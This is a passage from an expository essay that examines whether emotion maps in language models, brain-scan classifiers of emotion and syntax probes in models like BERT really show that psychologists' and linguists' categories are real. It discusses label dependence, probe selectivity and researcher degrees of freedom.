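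Their main statistical test compares each layer's map with human ratings of valence and arousal for the 17 emotion labels that a standard word list covers. They rotated and rescaled the map to fit the ratings as closely as possible, then shuffled the labels 2,000 times to see how often a shuffled map fit equally well. The fit was significant in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers, 17 of Mistral's 32 and 34 of Llama's 80.

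So the arrangement is not random. But shuffling the labels destroys both the order of the emotions along the line and any arousal axis, so a horseshoe built on valence alone would also pass the test. The geneticists' significance test had the same weakness. A better comparison would be with simulated emotions that differ only in valence, at the same levels of accuracy.

Choi and Weber also varied the method:

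- They tried other ways of turning accuracy into distance. The one they spell out, twice the accuracy minus 1, stretches the scale but still tops out at 1.
- They replaced MDS with UMAP, another mapping method, and found significant agreement with the ratings in 41 layers of Gemma but only 10 of Mistral. UMAP worked from the same distances, so any saturation was still there.
- They replaced the accuracies with cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between the average activations for two emotions. The emotions still formed sensible groups, and the fit with human ratings was significant across the layers.

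The cosine check is the best of these because it removes the accuracy ceiling. It makes the simplest version of the horseshoe explanation less likely but doesn't rule out the explanation altogether, since any measure that levels off at large distances can bend a line.

Choi and Weber also used Isomap, which uses only the distances between close neighbors and estimates longer distances by adding these up along a path. It straightened the V into a line from negative to positive. A one-dimensional Isomap preserved the emotions' neighborhoods clearly better than one-dimensional MDS did, while in two or more dimensions the methods were about equal. They see this as evidence that the emotions really lie on a gentle curve. But adding up short distances is also a way to undo saturation, so a straight line that MDS had bent would give the same result.

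Choi and Weber also found a V with neutral near the point in EEG data from 123 people who had watched 28 video clips. They suggest that models and brains may share principles for representing emotion, though they say this is not evidence of shared encoding. But the model and brain maps both came from classifier accuracies and MDS, so any artifact in one could easily be in the other.

One experiment could have produced some evidence against the curve. If the V describes where a model's activations normally lie, pushing them straight from joy to anger should take them outside that region and produce worse text than a route through neutral. Three people rated sentences that Llama wrote under both conditions. On a ten-point coherence scale, the direct route to anger scored 2.47 and the route through neutral 2.40. The route through neutral produced slightly more recognizable English words, and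 Choi and Weber fairly call the result inconclusive.

Comparing sadness with anger is a more direct test. Both are unpleasant, but people rate anger as much more arousing. If the second axis is arousal, anger should score much higher on it than sadness. If the axis is a by-product of bending a line of valence, the two should score about the same unless one is more unpleasant than the other. The same test would work with two pleasant emotions, relief and excitement.

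### Two names for one plane

Even if a plane passed this test, the result would not determine which axes to use. Russell described the plane by valence and arousal. In 1985 the psychologists David Watson and Auke Tellegen proposed positive affect, which runs from sluggish to enthusiastic, and negative affect, which runs from calm to distressed. Their axes are Russell's turned by 45 degrees, and Russell had already said that this rotation would describe the circle equally well. Here is how the two pairs of axes describe the four emotions from the first example.

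| Emotion | Valence | Arousal | Positive affect | Negative affect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excited | 0.66 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Tense | −0.05 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Sad | −0.89 | −0.46 | −0.95 | 0.30 |
| Calm | 0.72 | −0.69 | 0.02 | −1.00 |

Excited and tense are 0.75 apart under either pair of axes, and all the other distances stay the same. A psychologist might prefer the second pair because she thinks one system in the brain produces enthusiasm and another produces distress. That would be a good reason if it were true, but she couldn't have learned it from the positions of the points.

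PCA returns a particular pair of axes, and in Claude the first lies close to valence. But which axes it returns depends on the list of words. Adding more words like "enthusiastic" and "sluggish" would tilt the first axis toward positive affect.

Because Choi and Weber rotated each map to fit the ratings, their test cannot distinguish Russell's axes from Watson and Tellegen's. If they rotated the human ratings by 45 degrees and relabeled them as positive and negative affect, the fit would be exactly the same in every layer.

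## Does decoding a theory's categories show that the categories are real?

Researchers can run PCA or MDS without deciding in advance which items belong together, but to train a classifier they must first label the data with a theory's categories. Training then picks out whatever differences in the data predict those labels. If the classifier labels new data correctly, researchers may conclude that the categories exist in whatever produced the data. Neuroscientists drew this conclusion about emotions in the human brain, and psychologists disputed it, years before anyone built an emotion probe for a language model.

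### Reading emotions from brain scans

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in tens of thousands of small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels. Researchers had used fMRI in more than two hundred studies of emotion without finding a region that responds consistently to one emotion and to no other. In *Identifying Emotions on the Basis of Neural Activation* (2013), Kassam, Markey and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on many voxels at once, a technique called multi-voxel pattern analysis. Ten actors put themselves into nine emotional states on cue. For each test scan, the classifier ranked the nine emotions from most to least likely. The correct emotion ranked between second and third on average, while guessing would have placed it fifth.

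*Discrete neural signatures of basic emotions* (Saarimäki, Gotsopoulos and colleagues, 2016) used the same technique to test basic-emotion theory. In three experiments with 48 people, the researchers induced disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, anger and surprise with short films or mental imagery. The classifier identified emotions induced by either method. It also worked when trained on one method and tested on the other, and when trained on some people and tested on others. The researchers concluded that each emotion has a specific neural signature, spread over regions that include the prefrontal cortex and the precuneus.

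The transfer between films and imagery is the most impressive of these results, because someone imagining a scene isn't seeing or hearing a film. But successful classification doesn't favor categories over dimensions. When Kassam and colleagues ran a factor analysis on their scans, they found valence, arousal, sociality (whether the emotion involves other people) and lust. Scans of the same ten people therefore yielded both nine decodable categories and the two dimensions that dimensional theorists favor, valence and arousal.

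### An average that never occurs

Clark-Polner, Johnson and Barrett objected in 2017 that a pattern separating two categories is a statistical summary that need not occur in any single instance of either. They used mathematical simulations to make the point, but a much smaller example also illustrates it. Suppose a scanner measures only six regions, and every instance of emotion activates exactly one of them.

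| | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 | Region 4 | Region 5 | Region 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of heights | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fear of spiders | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fear of an exam | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average fear** | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anger at a driver | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Anger at a colleague | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Anger at a computer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
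| **Average anger** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

A classifier can add the activity in regions 1 to 3 and subtract the activity in regions 4 to 6. Every instance of fear scores 1 and every instance of anger scores −1, so the classifier is never wrong, even on new instances of these six kinds. Yet nobody in the example has the average fear pattern, with three regions weakly active. The correlation between any two of the six patterns is −0.2, so the pattern for fear of heights is no more like the one for fear of spiders than the one for anger at a driver.

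The six kinds of instance can also be divided into two groups of three in nine other ways, and a classifier would be perfect on each of them. One of these divisions puts heights, spiders and the driver in one group and the exam, the colleague and the computer in the other. Perfect accuracy therefore can't show that "fear" and "anger" are the right groups.

A harder test would leave out one kind of fear and one kind of anger during training. If the classifier had been trained without the exam or computer instances, it would have learned nothing about regions 3 and 6, so it could only guess on those instances. A signature common to all fear would have carried over to the kind of fear left out of training.

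The example is fairly realistic. *More than labels*, a 2024 study of how the brain represents emotion words, reports that in the same team's earlier work on fear, most of the brain activity that predicted how afraid people felt depended on the situation. Different regions predicted fear of heights and fear of spiders.

The experiments with films and imagery come closer than most to passing the harder test, but whether they pass depends on how much the situations varied. If the frightening films and imagined scenes mostly involved someone about to attack, a classifier trained on one could work on the other by detecting a response to attack, which is only one kind of fear.

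### The same data without the labels

If emotion categories are the natural groups in the data, a method that never sees the labels might find them. Azari, Westlin and colleagues tested this in *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* (2020). On each of three datasets, they compared supervised learning, which uses labels supplied by the researcher, with unsupervised clustering, which uses none.

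In the first, 16 people in a scanner listened to scenarios written to cause fear, sadness or happiness and imagined themselves in them. A neural network trained on five of a person's six runs in the scanner identified the intended emotion in the sixth run 46 percent of the time, against 33 percent by chance. The researchers then dropped the labels and fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which describes data as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clusters. They chose the number of clusters using a criterion that penalizes extra ones. One cluster was best for eight people, two for six people and three for only two people. When there was more than one cluster, each contained a mixture of fear, sadness and happiness.

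The second dataset came from 46 people who wore heart sensors in daily life for 14 days. When a person's heartbeat changed markedly without physical movement, a phone app prompted them to describe their feelings in their own words. A classifier used six measures of heart activity to predict which of a person's three most common words they had given, and it was right 47 percent of the time. Few classifiers trained on shuffled labels did as well, which is a better test than comparing with one third because people used some words more than others. The number of clusters varied from person to person. Most clusters contained several emotion words and most words appeared in several clusters, even for one person whose emotions the classifier named correctly 82 percent of the time.

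The third dataset contained 853 people's ratings of film clips, in which Cowen and Keltner had found 27 varieties of emotion. Azari and colleagues applied a clustering method designed for this kind of data to the 34 emotion words and found no clear number of groups. They then tried to predict a clip's emotion from 14 other ratings, such as valence, arousal and safety. For the nine most common emotions, a classifier was right 47 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent by chance, while clustering found three groups.

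These three groups are mixtures of categories, as they say. But the one they describe contains adoration, aesthetic appreciation, awe, nostalgia, romance and sexual desire, which are all broadly pleasant, and the three emotions missing from it are anxiety, disgust and fear. The clustering may simply reflect valence, which was one of the 14 ratings.

### What clustering can miss

Azari and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between the methods. Emotion words may refer to loose populations of varied instances, as constructionists believe. Or the categories may be biological but produce a signal that is small compared with everything else that affects the data, such as what a participant ate for breakfast.

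The 46 percent accuracy in the scanner makes the second explanation quite plausible. If the three emotions produced three bell-shaped clouds, all equally far apart, an ideal classifier would reach that accuracy with the centers only about 0.6 standard deviations apart. Clouds that close overlap heavily, and with 180 trials per person a clustering method has little chance of separating them. Even two clouds form a single hump unless their centers are more than two standard deviations apart, and at that distance an ideal classifier is already right 84 percent of the time.

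The researchers tested their method on synthetic brain images to check that it could find categories. They gave each artificial emotion its own randomly placed spots of activity, varied the strength of the spots from trial to trial, and added noise. The clustering recovered the emotions. With far more noise than real scans contain, it still scored 40 percent, which they compare with a chance level of 33 percent.

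That last figure means little, because labeling each cluster by its most common emotion and then counting the trials that match pushes the score above 33 percent even when the clusters are random. For 180 trials divided at random into three equal clusters, the score would be about 38 or 39 percent. The results at ordinary noise levels are more useful, but emotion was the only thing that varied in the synthetic images apart from noise. A real scan also reflects the sound of the scenario, the objects in it and how tired the listener is. The test shows that clustering finds emotion categories when they are the main structure in the data, but nobody claims that they are the main structure in a brain scan.

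The clusters in the scanner data didn't match valence or arousal either. If failing to match the clusters counted against fear and sadness, it would count equally against valence and arousal, which constructionists themselves regard as ingredients of emotion.

So the clustering results are weak evidence against basic emotions, and the researchers don't claim otherwise. They describe the work as a proof of concept, say that its goal is not "to provide evidence for a particular hypothesis," and admit that it can't determine which explanation is right. Their team included people from both sides, including Barrett and Philip Kragel, who had reported distinct brain patterns for emotions.

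### The reply from distributed signatures

Kragel and Kevin LaBar, who used films and music, defended the idea that an emotion's signature is a pattern across the whole brain. Saarimäki, Ejtehadian and colleagues (2018) extended this idea to 14 emotions in *Distributed affective space represents multiple emotion categories across the human brain*. Twenty-five women listened to short narratives and imagined the events happening to them. A classifier reliably recognized 12 of the 14 emotions from their brain activity; chance accuracy was 6.7 percent.

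Their view answers the old complaint that no region is dedicated to fear, but not the objection from Clark-Polner, Johnson and Barrett, which applies to an average over many regions as much as to one over few. The study also makes decoding look less useful as a test of basic-emotion theory. Eight of the 14 emotions, including gratitude, longing and shame, are ones the theory doesn't usually count as basic. If decoding an emotion showed that it was a distinct biological kind, most of these eight would qualify too. Saarimäki and colleagues accept something close to this, concluding that both basic and non-basic emotions have distinguishable neural bases.

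Two features of the design also leave room for other explanations. Each narrative appeared in two of the eight runs, and the researchers trained on seven runs and tested on the eighth, so the classifier had always been trained on scans of the same person imagining the same scene. It could have done well by recognizing the dark parking lot instead of the fear. Each trial also began by showing the participant the name of the target emotion for two seconds, as preparation.

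The second feature matters because a word alone may produce much of the pattern. Participants in *More than labels* saw emotion words without any attempt to make them feel the emotions, yet their brain patterns strikingly resembled those reported in studies of felt emotion. The paper made this comparison only informally and says that an ideal study would make it directly. If the resemblance holds up, some of the best-known classifiers of human emotion may partly be detecting what people know about emotion words. That would not explain every success, because Kassam and colleagues trained a classifier on trials that used emotion words and then identified disgust in people who were only looking at pictures. Disgust was the only emotion they tested this way.

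### The argument since 2020

The largest study in favor of categories is *The Neural Representation of Visually Evoked Emotion Is High-Dimensional, Categorical, and Distributed* (Horikawa et al., 2020). Horikawa and colleagues scanned five people watching more than 2,000 film clips from Cowen and Keltner's collection and predicted dozens of emotions from the scans. Ratings of emotion categories predicted activity in most brain regions better than ratings of dimensions such as valence did. The researchers also clustered the scans and related the clusters to the emotion ratings.

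*Exploring Theory-Laden Observations in the Brain Basis of Emotional Experience* (Westlin, Singh and colleagues, 2025) challenges the clustering. Before running it, Horikawa and colleagues kept only the voxels that the emotion ratings predicted best. They also set the number of clusters at 27, the number Cowen and Keltner had found, with 15 and 50 as alternatives. These choices made it almost certain that the clusters would be related to the ratings. The objection is sound, but it doesn't apply to the decoding results, which did not depend on the clusters.

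Westlin and colleagues then clustered the whole-brain data again, using a statistical criterion to set the number. This gave 11 to 14 clusters, depending on the person. The clusters shared almost no information with the emotion ratings (an average of 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1). They also differed between people, as the researchers had predicted from the constructionist view.

Some of the numbers behind this conclusion are weaker evidence than they seem. On average, one person's clusters overlapped with another's by 7.3 percent, which the paper treats as very low. But if two people had identical sets of 12 clusters, the average would still be only about 8 percent, because each cluster would overlap completely with one of the other person's clusters and not at all with the other 11. Better evidence that people differ is that two of the five participants had no cluster that overlapped by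 40 percent or more with anyone else's.

The researchers repeated the procedure to show that the clusters were stable, and obtained a Rand index of 0.85. The Rand index is the share of all pairs of trials that are either together in both clusterings or apart in both. With 12 clusters of equal size, most pairs are apart in any clustering, so two unrelated clusterings would also score about 0.85. A version of the index corrects for this, but the paper cites the original. The score of 0.85 is weak evidence of stability unless the researchers used the corrected version.

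Westlin and colleagues also compared the clusters with 73 semantic features of the film clips and again found almost no shared information (0.026). People's brains certainly respond to what they watch, so the clusters may reflect something else, such as drowsiness or movement in the scanner. In that case, we can learn little about emotion from their failure to match emotion categories.

Defenders of neural signatures have tried clustering too. *Cerebral topographies of perceived and felt emotions*, a 2025 study of people watching films, found that the two largest groups in the brain data were fear-related emotions and a combination of amusement and confusion. Self-reports from the same study divided mainly by valence. We would not expect these groupings if each basic emotion had its own well-separated pattern. But the researchers grouped emotions they had already named, not individual moments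 of feeling, so the result can't show whether the instances of fear belong together.

Both sides now accept that classifiers can tell emotions apart in brain scans, and few argue that each emotion has a single brain region. They still disagree about whether the instances of an emotion share anything beyond what researchers built into the labels and the choice of situations. No study so far has settled this. Doing so would take a wide range of situations for each emotion, many scans of each person, and a classifier tested on kinds of situation that were not in its training data.

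### Emotion labels in language models

The emotion vectors in Claude and Gemma depend in the same way on the labels researchers chose. The averaging procedure returns a vector for any label, including "stories in which it rains," so finding an "afraid" vector is no evidence that fear is a natural category in the model.

High decoding accuracy wouldn't show that a theory's categories are real. Hollowell's word counts identified emotions as accurately as the models' own vectors did, but that doesn't mean a table of word frequencies contains 171 real emotions. A stricter test is whether a vector built from some kinds of fear also identifies other kinds. Hollowell's matching across story topics comes closer to this test, but Claude had described frightened people in much the same words whatever the topic, so the matches could reflect shared wording.

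The gap that Azari and colleagues found in people also appears in language models, where the probes of Iyer and colleagues recovered finer emotion categories than clustering did. Clustering could miss finer categories that are present, because activations also reflect topic, style and grammar, any of which may vary more than emotion does.

Models are easier to measure and manipulate than brains. A laboratory can collect thousands of stories about each kind of fear and record every activation exactly, so scarce data and scanner noise no longer limit the results. *A critique of multi-voxel pattern analysis* argues that decoding is not a reliable guide to the information a brain uses, and neuroscientists have few ways to check by changing a pattern and observing the effect. Researchers who study models routinely do this by adding an emotion vector to the activations and reading what the model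 writes.

But steering with an average has the weakness shown in the six-region example. Adding the average fear pattern there would put a third of a unit into each of three regions, a state no frightened person in the example is ever in. The system might well behave as if afraid, because each region contributes something, so the experiment would seem to confirm a single fear pattern that doesn't exist.

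Researchers could instead steer a model with vectors that are each made from one kind of fear. If the vector for fear of heights made the model write about all kinds of fear, the different fears would share something that the model uses. If it made the model write only about cliffs and dizziness, the general "afraid" vector would be closer to a list of separate fears.

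## Do probes show that language models rediscover linguists' grammar?

Researchers argued about grammar in language models several years before they argued about emotion. Linguists have marked up the structure of tens of thousands of sentences by hand, and anyone can compare a probe's output with this markup, which ought to make grammar the easier case. But linguists disagree about what that structure is, so a probe that reproduces the markup matches one school's analysis.

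### The textbook order

In 2018 Google released BERT, an early language model trained mainly to fill in missing words. Before such models, engineers often built language software as a pipeline. One program tagged each word's part of speech, another worked out the syntax, and later ones identified who did what to whom and which expressions referred to the same thing. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) reported that BERT's layers follow this order.

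They trained probes on eight labeling tasks while leaving BERT itself unchanged. For each task they trained a series of probes. One had access only to the word embeddings that enter the network (layer 0), the next also had layer 1, and so on up to all 24 layers. If Δ(ℓ) is the improvement in the score when layer ℓ becomes available, then

expected layer = Σ ℓ·Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ), summed over layers 1 to 24.

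This is roughly the average layer at which the probe starts to get an example right, counting only examples that need context. Their other measure, the center of gravity, came from a single probe with access to every layer. The probe learned a weight for each layer, and the center of gravity is the weighted average of the layer numbers.

Tenney and colleagues reported the same order on both measures: parts of speech, phrases, links between words, semantic roles (who did what to whom), and finally coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). The order held only on average. In a sentence about a player who "smoked Toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labeled Toronto a place, then changed the label to an organization after identifying it as the thing being smoked. Tenney and colleagues called the work exploratory.

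The result became widely accepted. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found a similar order in a Dutch model and a multilingual one, although the information for each task was spread over several layers.

### What the average hides

In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) calculated how closely each measure followed the pipeline's order across all eight tasks. The expected layer had a correlation of 0.933 with that order, but the center of gravity had a correlation of only 0.319, which could easily arise by chance with eight tasks (p = 0.44).

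They argued that the expected layer conflates how late the improvement on a task occurs with how widely it is spread across layers. Suppose BERT's layers add ten points to the score on each of two tasks. On one task, layer 1 adds eight points and layer 2 adds two, so the expected layer is 1.2. On the other, layer 1 adds 5.4 points and each of the remaining 23 layers adds 0.2, so the expected layer is 6.5. Layer 1 contributes most to both tasks, and the layers around layer 6 add little to either. In the original results, the improvement peaked within the first four layers on every task, and in the first layer on six of the eight. The tasks concerned with meaning had later expected layers because small improvements continued up to the top layers.

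Spread affects the center of gravity differently. Equal weights on layers 0 to 24 give a center of gravity of 12, the middle layer, and two of the most semantic tasks had nearly equal weights. This probably explains much of the disagreement between the measures. Niu and colleagues conclude that the data fit a pipeline no better than they fit syntax and meaning running in parallel through the layers, with meaning spread more evenly. However, the progression Tenney and colleagues described covered only five tasks, and the two with nearly equal weights were not among them.

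Niu and colleagues also reexamined a 2019 study by Ganesh Jawahar, Benoît Sagot and Djamé Seddah, which had placed surface information in BERT's lower layers, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top. Surface tasks, such as judging a sentence's length, peaked early, at layers 3 and 4 of 12. But the three syntactic tasks peaked at layers 6, 7 and 9, and four of the five semantic tasks peaked at those same layers. Niu and colleagues then built a probe that learns which layers and words to rely on, and trained it from 20 random starting points. The layers it relied on had a rank correlation of 0.503 with the proposed order across all tasks, but only 0.134 without the surface tasks.

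This second test is weaker than it looks. Three of the five "semantic" tasks concern verb tense or whether the subject or object is singular or plural. Niu and colleagues agree with a reviewer that these arguably belong to grammar, in which case nobody should expect them to separate from syntax.

Surface information comes first, but there is no firm evidence that syntax comes before meaning. The probes were more consistent in which words they relied on than in which layers. A probe for the subject's number relied on the subject noun, and a probe for tense relied on the verb, but the preferred layer changed with the sentence and the random starting point. *Derivational Probing* (2025) examines order within syntax alone, tracking how each part of a sentence's tree develops across the layers, from small local structures to the overall shape.

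### A tree inside the activations

The pipeline studies tested where in a model a probe could find grammatical labels. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) asked whether the model also contains whole sentence trees. In dependency grammar, each word except one depends on another word, and the links form a tree. In "The chef who went to the store was out of food," the word "was" directly follows "store" but is four links away from it in the tree. It is one link from "chef," which is its subject.

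The structural probe looks for a matrix B such that

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ d(i, j),

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the activations for two words and d(i, j) is the number of links between them. The matrix picks out the part of the activations that might hold syntax and ignores the rest. The distance is squared because squared distances can reproduce a tree exactly. Place three words at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Neighbors are at a squared distance of 1 and the two ends are at a squared distance of 2, which is the number of links between them. By Pythagoras's theorem, the same works for any tree if every link has its own perpendicular direction.

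Hewitt and Manning trained the probe's matrix B on newspaper sentences that linguists had annotated, then joined the words of each new sentence into the tree with the smallest total distance between linked words. With activations from the larger version of BERT, 82.5 percent of the links were correct. Linking each word to the next one got 48.9 percent. The best baseline, which passed word embeddings through an untrained network with random weights, got 59.8 percent. The probe needed only 64 to 128 of the 1,024 dimensions.

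Since the probe was trained on annotated trees, the probe itself might have learned the grammar from them instead of finding it in BERT. The random network is good evidence against the simplest version of this worry, because the same probe with the same training did much worse on it. But in *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, an explanation of the work for a wider audience, Hewitt accepts that a probe can be used to answer only a substitute question, which is whether the model encodes syntax in a form that this probe can extract.

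### Tags assigned at random

Later that year, Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. It randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags used for English, so "dog" might be tagged as a preposition wherever it appears. These assignments don't reflect grammar, so a probe can only memorize them word by word. The proposed measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

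They tested probes on ELMo, another model of the period.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate on the real tags, but the more flexible one, the neural network, is almost as good at learning random tags. Its 97.3 percent accuracy on the real tags is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. The random tags help to estimate what we called the artifact rate when discussing theories of emotion, and that rate appears to be high for the neural network.

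Measuring selectivity also changed the conclusion about where the model encodes grammar. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify in the first layer, which makes memorizing easier there.

The probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which works by prompting the model, scored 74.48 percent on random tags. That would have made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another of the paper's tests suggested otherwise. The paper questions the assumption behind control tasks, that randomness keeps the answers out of the model's activations. The activations usually reveal which word the model is processing, and the random tag depends only on the word, so the tag is recoverable too. This is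 a good reason not to treat selectivity as an exact measure of what the probe contributed. But a probe that learns arbitrary tags almost as well as real ones still gives poor evidence that the model organizes words by part of speech.

### Grammar without meaning

A probe could also work out much of a sentence's structure from its meaning, a problem that random tags don't address. Anyone who sees the words "dog," "bone" and "chewed" can guess how they connect. Linguists have long separated structure from meaning with sentences like Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously," which is grammatical but makes no sense.

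Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, built a test set on this principle. They replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in ordinary sentences with invented words that had suitable English endings, much as Lewis Carroll did in "Jabberwocky", and kept the syntax trees the same. They trained probes on normal text and tested them on both the original and altered sentences, reasoning that a probe that extracts only syntax should do equally well on each.

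One of their probes was a simple parser. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* had already found that such a parser recovers 11.1 percentage points more links in English than the structural probe, although the structural probe does better when scored by the correlation between distances. On the nonsense sentences, the parser's share of correct links fell by an average of 15.4 points across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. BERT still scored 20.4 points higher than a baseline that used only each word and its position.

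The structural probe lost more of its advantage. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell scored it by the rank correlation between predicted and true distances. BERT's lead over a baseline that ignores the words shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's shrank from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, just below the score of 0.584 for linking each word to its neighbor.

They explicitly decline to conclude that the models lack syntax. A probe trained on normal text may learn to rely on meaning because meaning helps, even if the activations also contain structure that doesn't depend on it. The models had also presumably never seen most of the invented words, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the drop. A fairer test would train the probes on nonsense sentences as well, but the study had too few invented words for this.

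Hall Maudslay and Cotterell add that even a perfect score would show less than people assume, because these probes recover only which words are linked. A five-word sentence has 125 possible trees of this kind, but just over a billion if each link also has a direction and one of 36 labels. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) helps address this limitation by applying the polar probe, which extends the structural probe to predict the direction and type of each link as well.

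### Different grammars, different results

Every probe described so far learned from annotations that follow a particular theory. *A Matter of Framing* (Kuznetsov and Gurevych, 2020) tested how much the theory matters by probing a multilingual version of BERT for semantic roles under three rival schemes on the same English sentences. PropBank uses a few numbered roles that apply to any verb, and only five of them appeared in the English data. VerbNet groups verbs into classes and uses roles such as Agent and Instrument. FrameNet describes situations, such as buying, and gives each its own roles, such as Buyer and Seller; 189 of these roles appeared in the data.

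The probes did about equally well, with accuracies of 96, 94 and 92 percent, but they drew on different layers. When reading the verb, the PropBank probe relied on the layers also used for syntax. The VerbNet and FrameNet probes relied more on layers holding information about individual words, as one might expect from schemes that sort verbs by meaning. Tenney and colleagues had placed semantic roles in the layers just after syntax, and Kuznetsov and Gurevych point out that earlier evidence for this came from PropBank, the scheme most closely tied to syntax.

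The different numbers of roles probably don't explain the shift, because German PropBank used only ten roles and its probe still behaved like the ones for VerbNet and FrameNet. Annotators had converted German PropBank from a corpus labeled with FrameNet, and Kuznetsov and Gurevych think it kept some of FrameNet's way of grouping verbs. If so, the probe's results reflected how the dataset was made.

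*Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2020) made the corresponding comparison for syntax by training structural probes on two annotation schemes in 13 languages. Universal Dependencies (UD) links content words directly, so in "chased from the room" it joins "chased" to "room" and attaches "from" to "room". Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) joins "chased" to "from" and "from" to "room".

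In BERT, the UD probe attached about 3 percent more of the words correctly than the SUD probe at layer 7, and about 4 percent more when the probes could combine all the layers. UD's advantage exceeded ten points in Italian and Japanese, but in Basque and Turkish the SUD probe did better in some layers. SUD trees are taller, averaging 5.91 links against 4.20 for UD, and UD's advantage tended to be larger in languages where this difference was larger. The correlation was 0.82, so the difference in tree height accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in UD's advantage between languages.

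Kulmizev and colleagues also trained full parsers, which could adjust BERT as they learned. These attached 89.9 percent of words correctly under UD and 89.6 percent under SUD, which was not a significant difference. The two grammars are therefore about equally learnable from BERT, and UD's advantage appears only with the simpler probe.

### Could a probe decide between rival grammars?

Kuznetsov and Gurevych suggest that researchers might use probes to compare linguistic theories, and the idea has some merit. A language model's initial training doesn't include syntax trees. So if its activations consistently fit one grammar better than another, across languages and types of probe, the better grammar has presumably captured something about how sentences work that the other missed.

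The comparison of UD with SUD shows how hard that condition is to meet. Researchers made the SUD trees by converting the UD ones, so the two sets contain nearly the same information, much as Russell's axes and those of Watson and Tellegen describe the same plane. Unlike rotating the axes, switching between the grammars changes the distances between words, so a distance-based probe can fit one grammar better than the other. But the better fit may only show that this probe works better on shorter trees.

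The probe's design also prevents it from settling some disputes. Linguists disagree about whether the preposition or the noun heads a phrase like "from the room". Hewitt and Manning chose to predict distances partly so that the probe could still recover roughly the right tree when the activations differed from the annotations on such points. That was sensible for finding syntax in general, but it means that neither side can cite the 82.5 percent as support.

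A linguist could also object that her theory is about human speakers, and that a model might predict text well in some other way. This objection is strongest against theories of how people acquire or mentally represent grammar, and weaker against claims about which patterns a language contains, since the model learned from the language.

The most promising approach is to look for a difference that one theory predicts but the probe's training trees do not contain. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) attempts this for Minimalism, the program Chomsky launched in the 1990s, which holds that grammar builds sentences in chunks called phases. The study trained structural probes on UD trees for 13 models, then compared each probe's results across different kinds of clause. In every model, an effect involving the subject and verb within a clause was negative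 for finite clauses (such as "that she left") and positive for infinitival ones ("her to leave") at most layers.

At their best layers, the probes recovered only 56 to 67 percent of the links. The paper argues that this doesn't matter because it compares each probe only with itself. That comparison accounts for errors that affect all clauses equally, but a probe could make different errors on finite and infinitival clauses, which differ in wording as well as structure. Every serious grammar distinguishes the two kinds of clause somehow, so the result favors phases only if rival grammars predict a different pattern.

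## How much do the researchers' choices decide the match?

The grammar probes' results varied with the annotation scheme, which was only one of the choices their designers had to make. In 2011 the psychologists Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn used the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for choices in an analysis that could reasonably have been made differently and that affect the result. A researcher who tries several versions and reports the most striking one will often find a pattern in pure noise.

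A researcher can mislead herself even if she runs only one analysis, as the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken argued in 2013. Suppose she plots some emotion vectors, notices that the third component seems to separate calm emotions from agitated ones, and tests that component against arousal ratings. She has run a single test in good faith. But if the second component had seemed to separate them better, she would have tested that one instead, so she had more than one way to get a match by chance.

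### What there is to choose

A study of emotion vectors involves at least eight choices: which emotion words to include, which stories to use, which tokens to average over, which layer to read, how to remove unwanted variation, which components to compare with human ratings, whose ratings to use, and how many clusters to look for. Hollowell measured how several of these affect the arousal correlation in Gemma 2 27B, which was 0.67 in his standard analysis. Besides the 1977 ratings, he used two larger modern sets, the NRC-VAD lexicon and one by Amy Beth Warriner and colleagues.

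| Choice | Standard analysis | Alternative | Arousal correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion words | All 171 | 27 at random | 0.43 (median) |
| Layer | 31 | 26 | −0.41 |
| Layer | 31 | 38 | 0.74 |
| Cleanup | Neutral-text directions removed | No cleanup | 0.62 |
| Component | Second | Best mixture of second and third | 0.75 |
| Human ratings | 1977 ratings | NRC-VAD | 0.64 |
| Human ratings | 1977 ratings | Warriner and colleagues | 0.50 |

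The cleanup hardly matters for arousal, but the word list matters a lot. The middle half of the random 27-word lists gave correlations from 0.19 to 0.65. One researcher could therefore report no arousal axis and another a good one, even if their short lists were equally sensible.

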